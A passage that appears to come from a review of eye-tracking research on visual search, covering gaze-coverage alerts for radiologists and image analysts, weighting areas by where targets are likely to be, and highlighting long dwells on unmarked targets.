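More recent studies have used some of the same measurements without showing them to the person searching. Matsumoto and colleagues, for example, measured how much of the lung three radiologists looked at but did not show them the result. An alert based on this measurement would need a threshold for how much coverage is enough, and the radiologists differed widely in how much they normally looked at. One option is to compare each person's coverage with their own coverage when searching similar images without an aid.

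Drew and Williams suggest giving more weight to uninspected areas where a target could plausibly be. An analyst looking for roadside bombs would then get an alert about an uninspected tree line but not about a pond, where a bomb is unlikely to be. The software would need to know where targets are likely to be, and an enemy who understood its assumptions could hide targets in the places it ignored.

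An alert based on coverage would not help someone who looked at an unmarked target and took the missing mark to mean nothing was there, because the software would count that place as searched. To catch such a miss, the software could instead highlight unmarked places where the person's gaze had stayed for a long time, as Kundel and colleagues did with circles in 1990.
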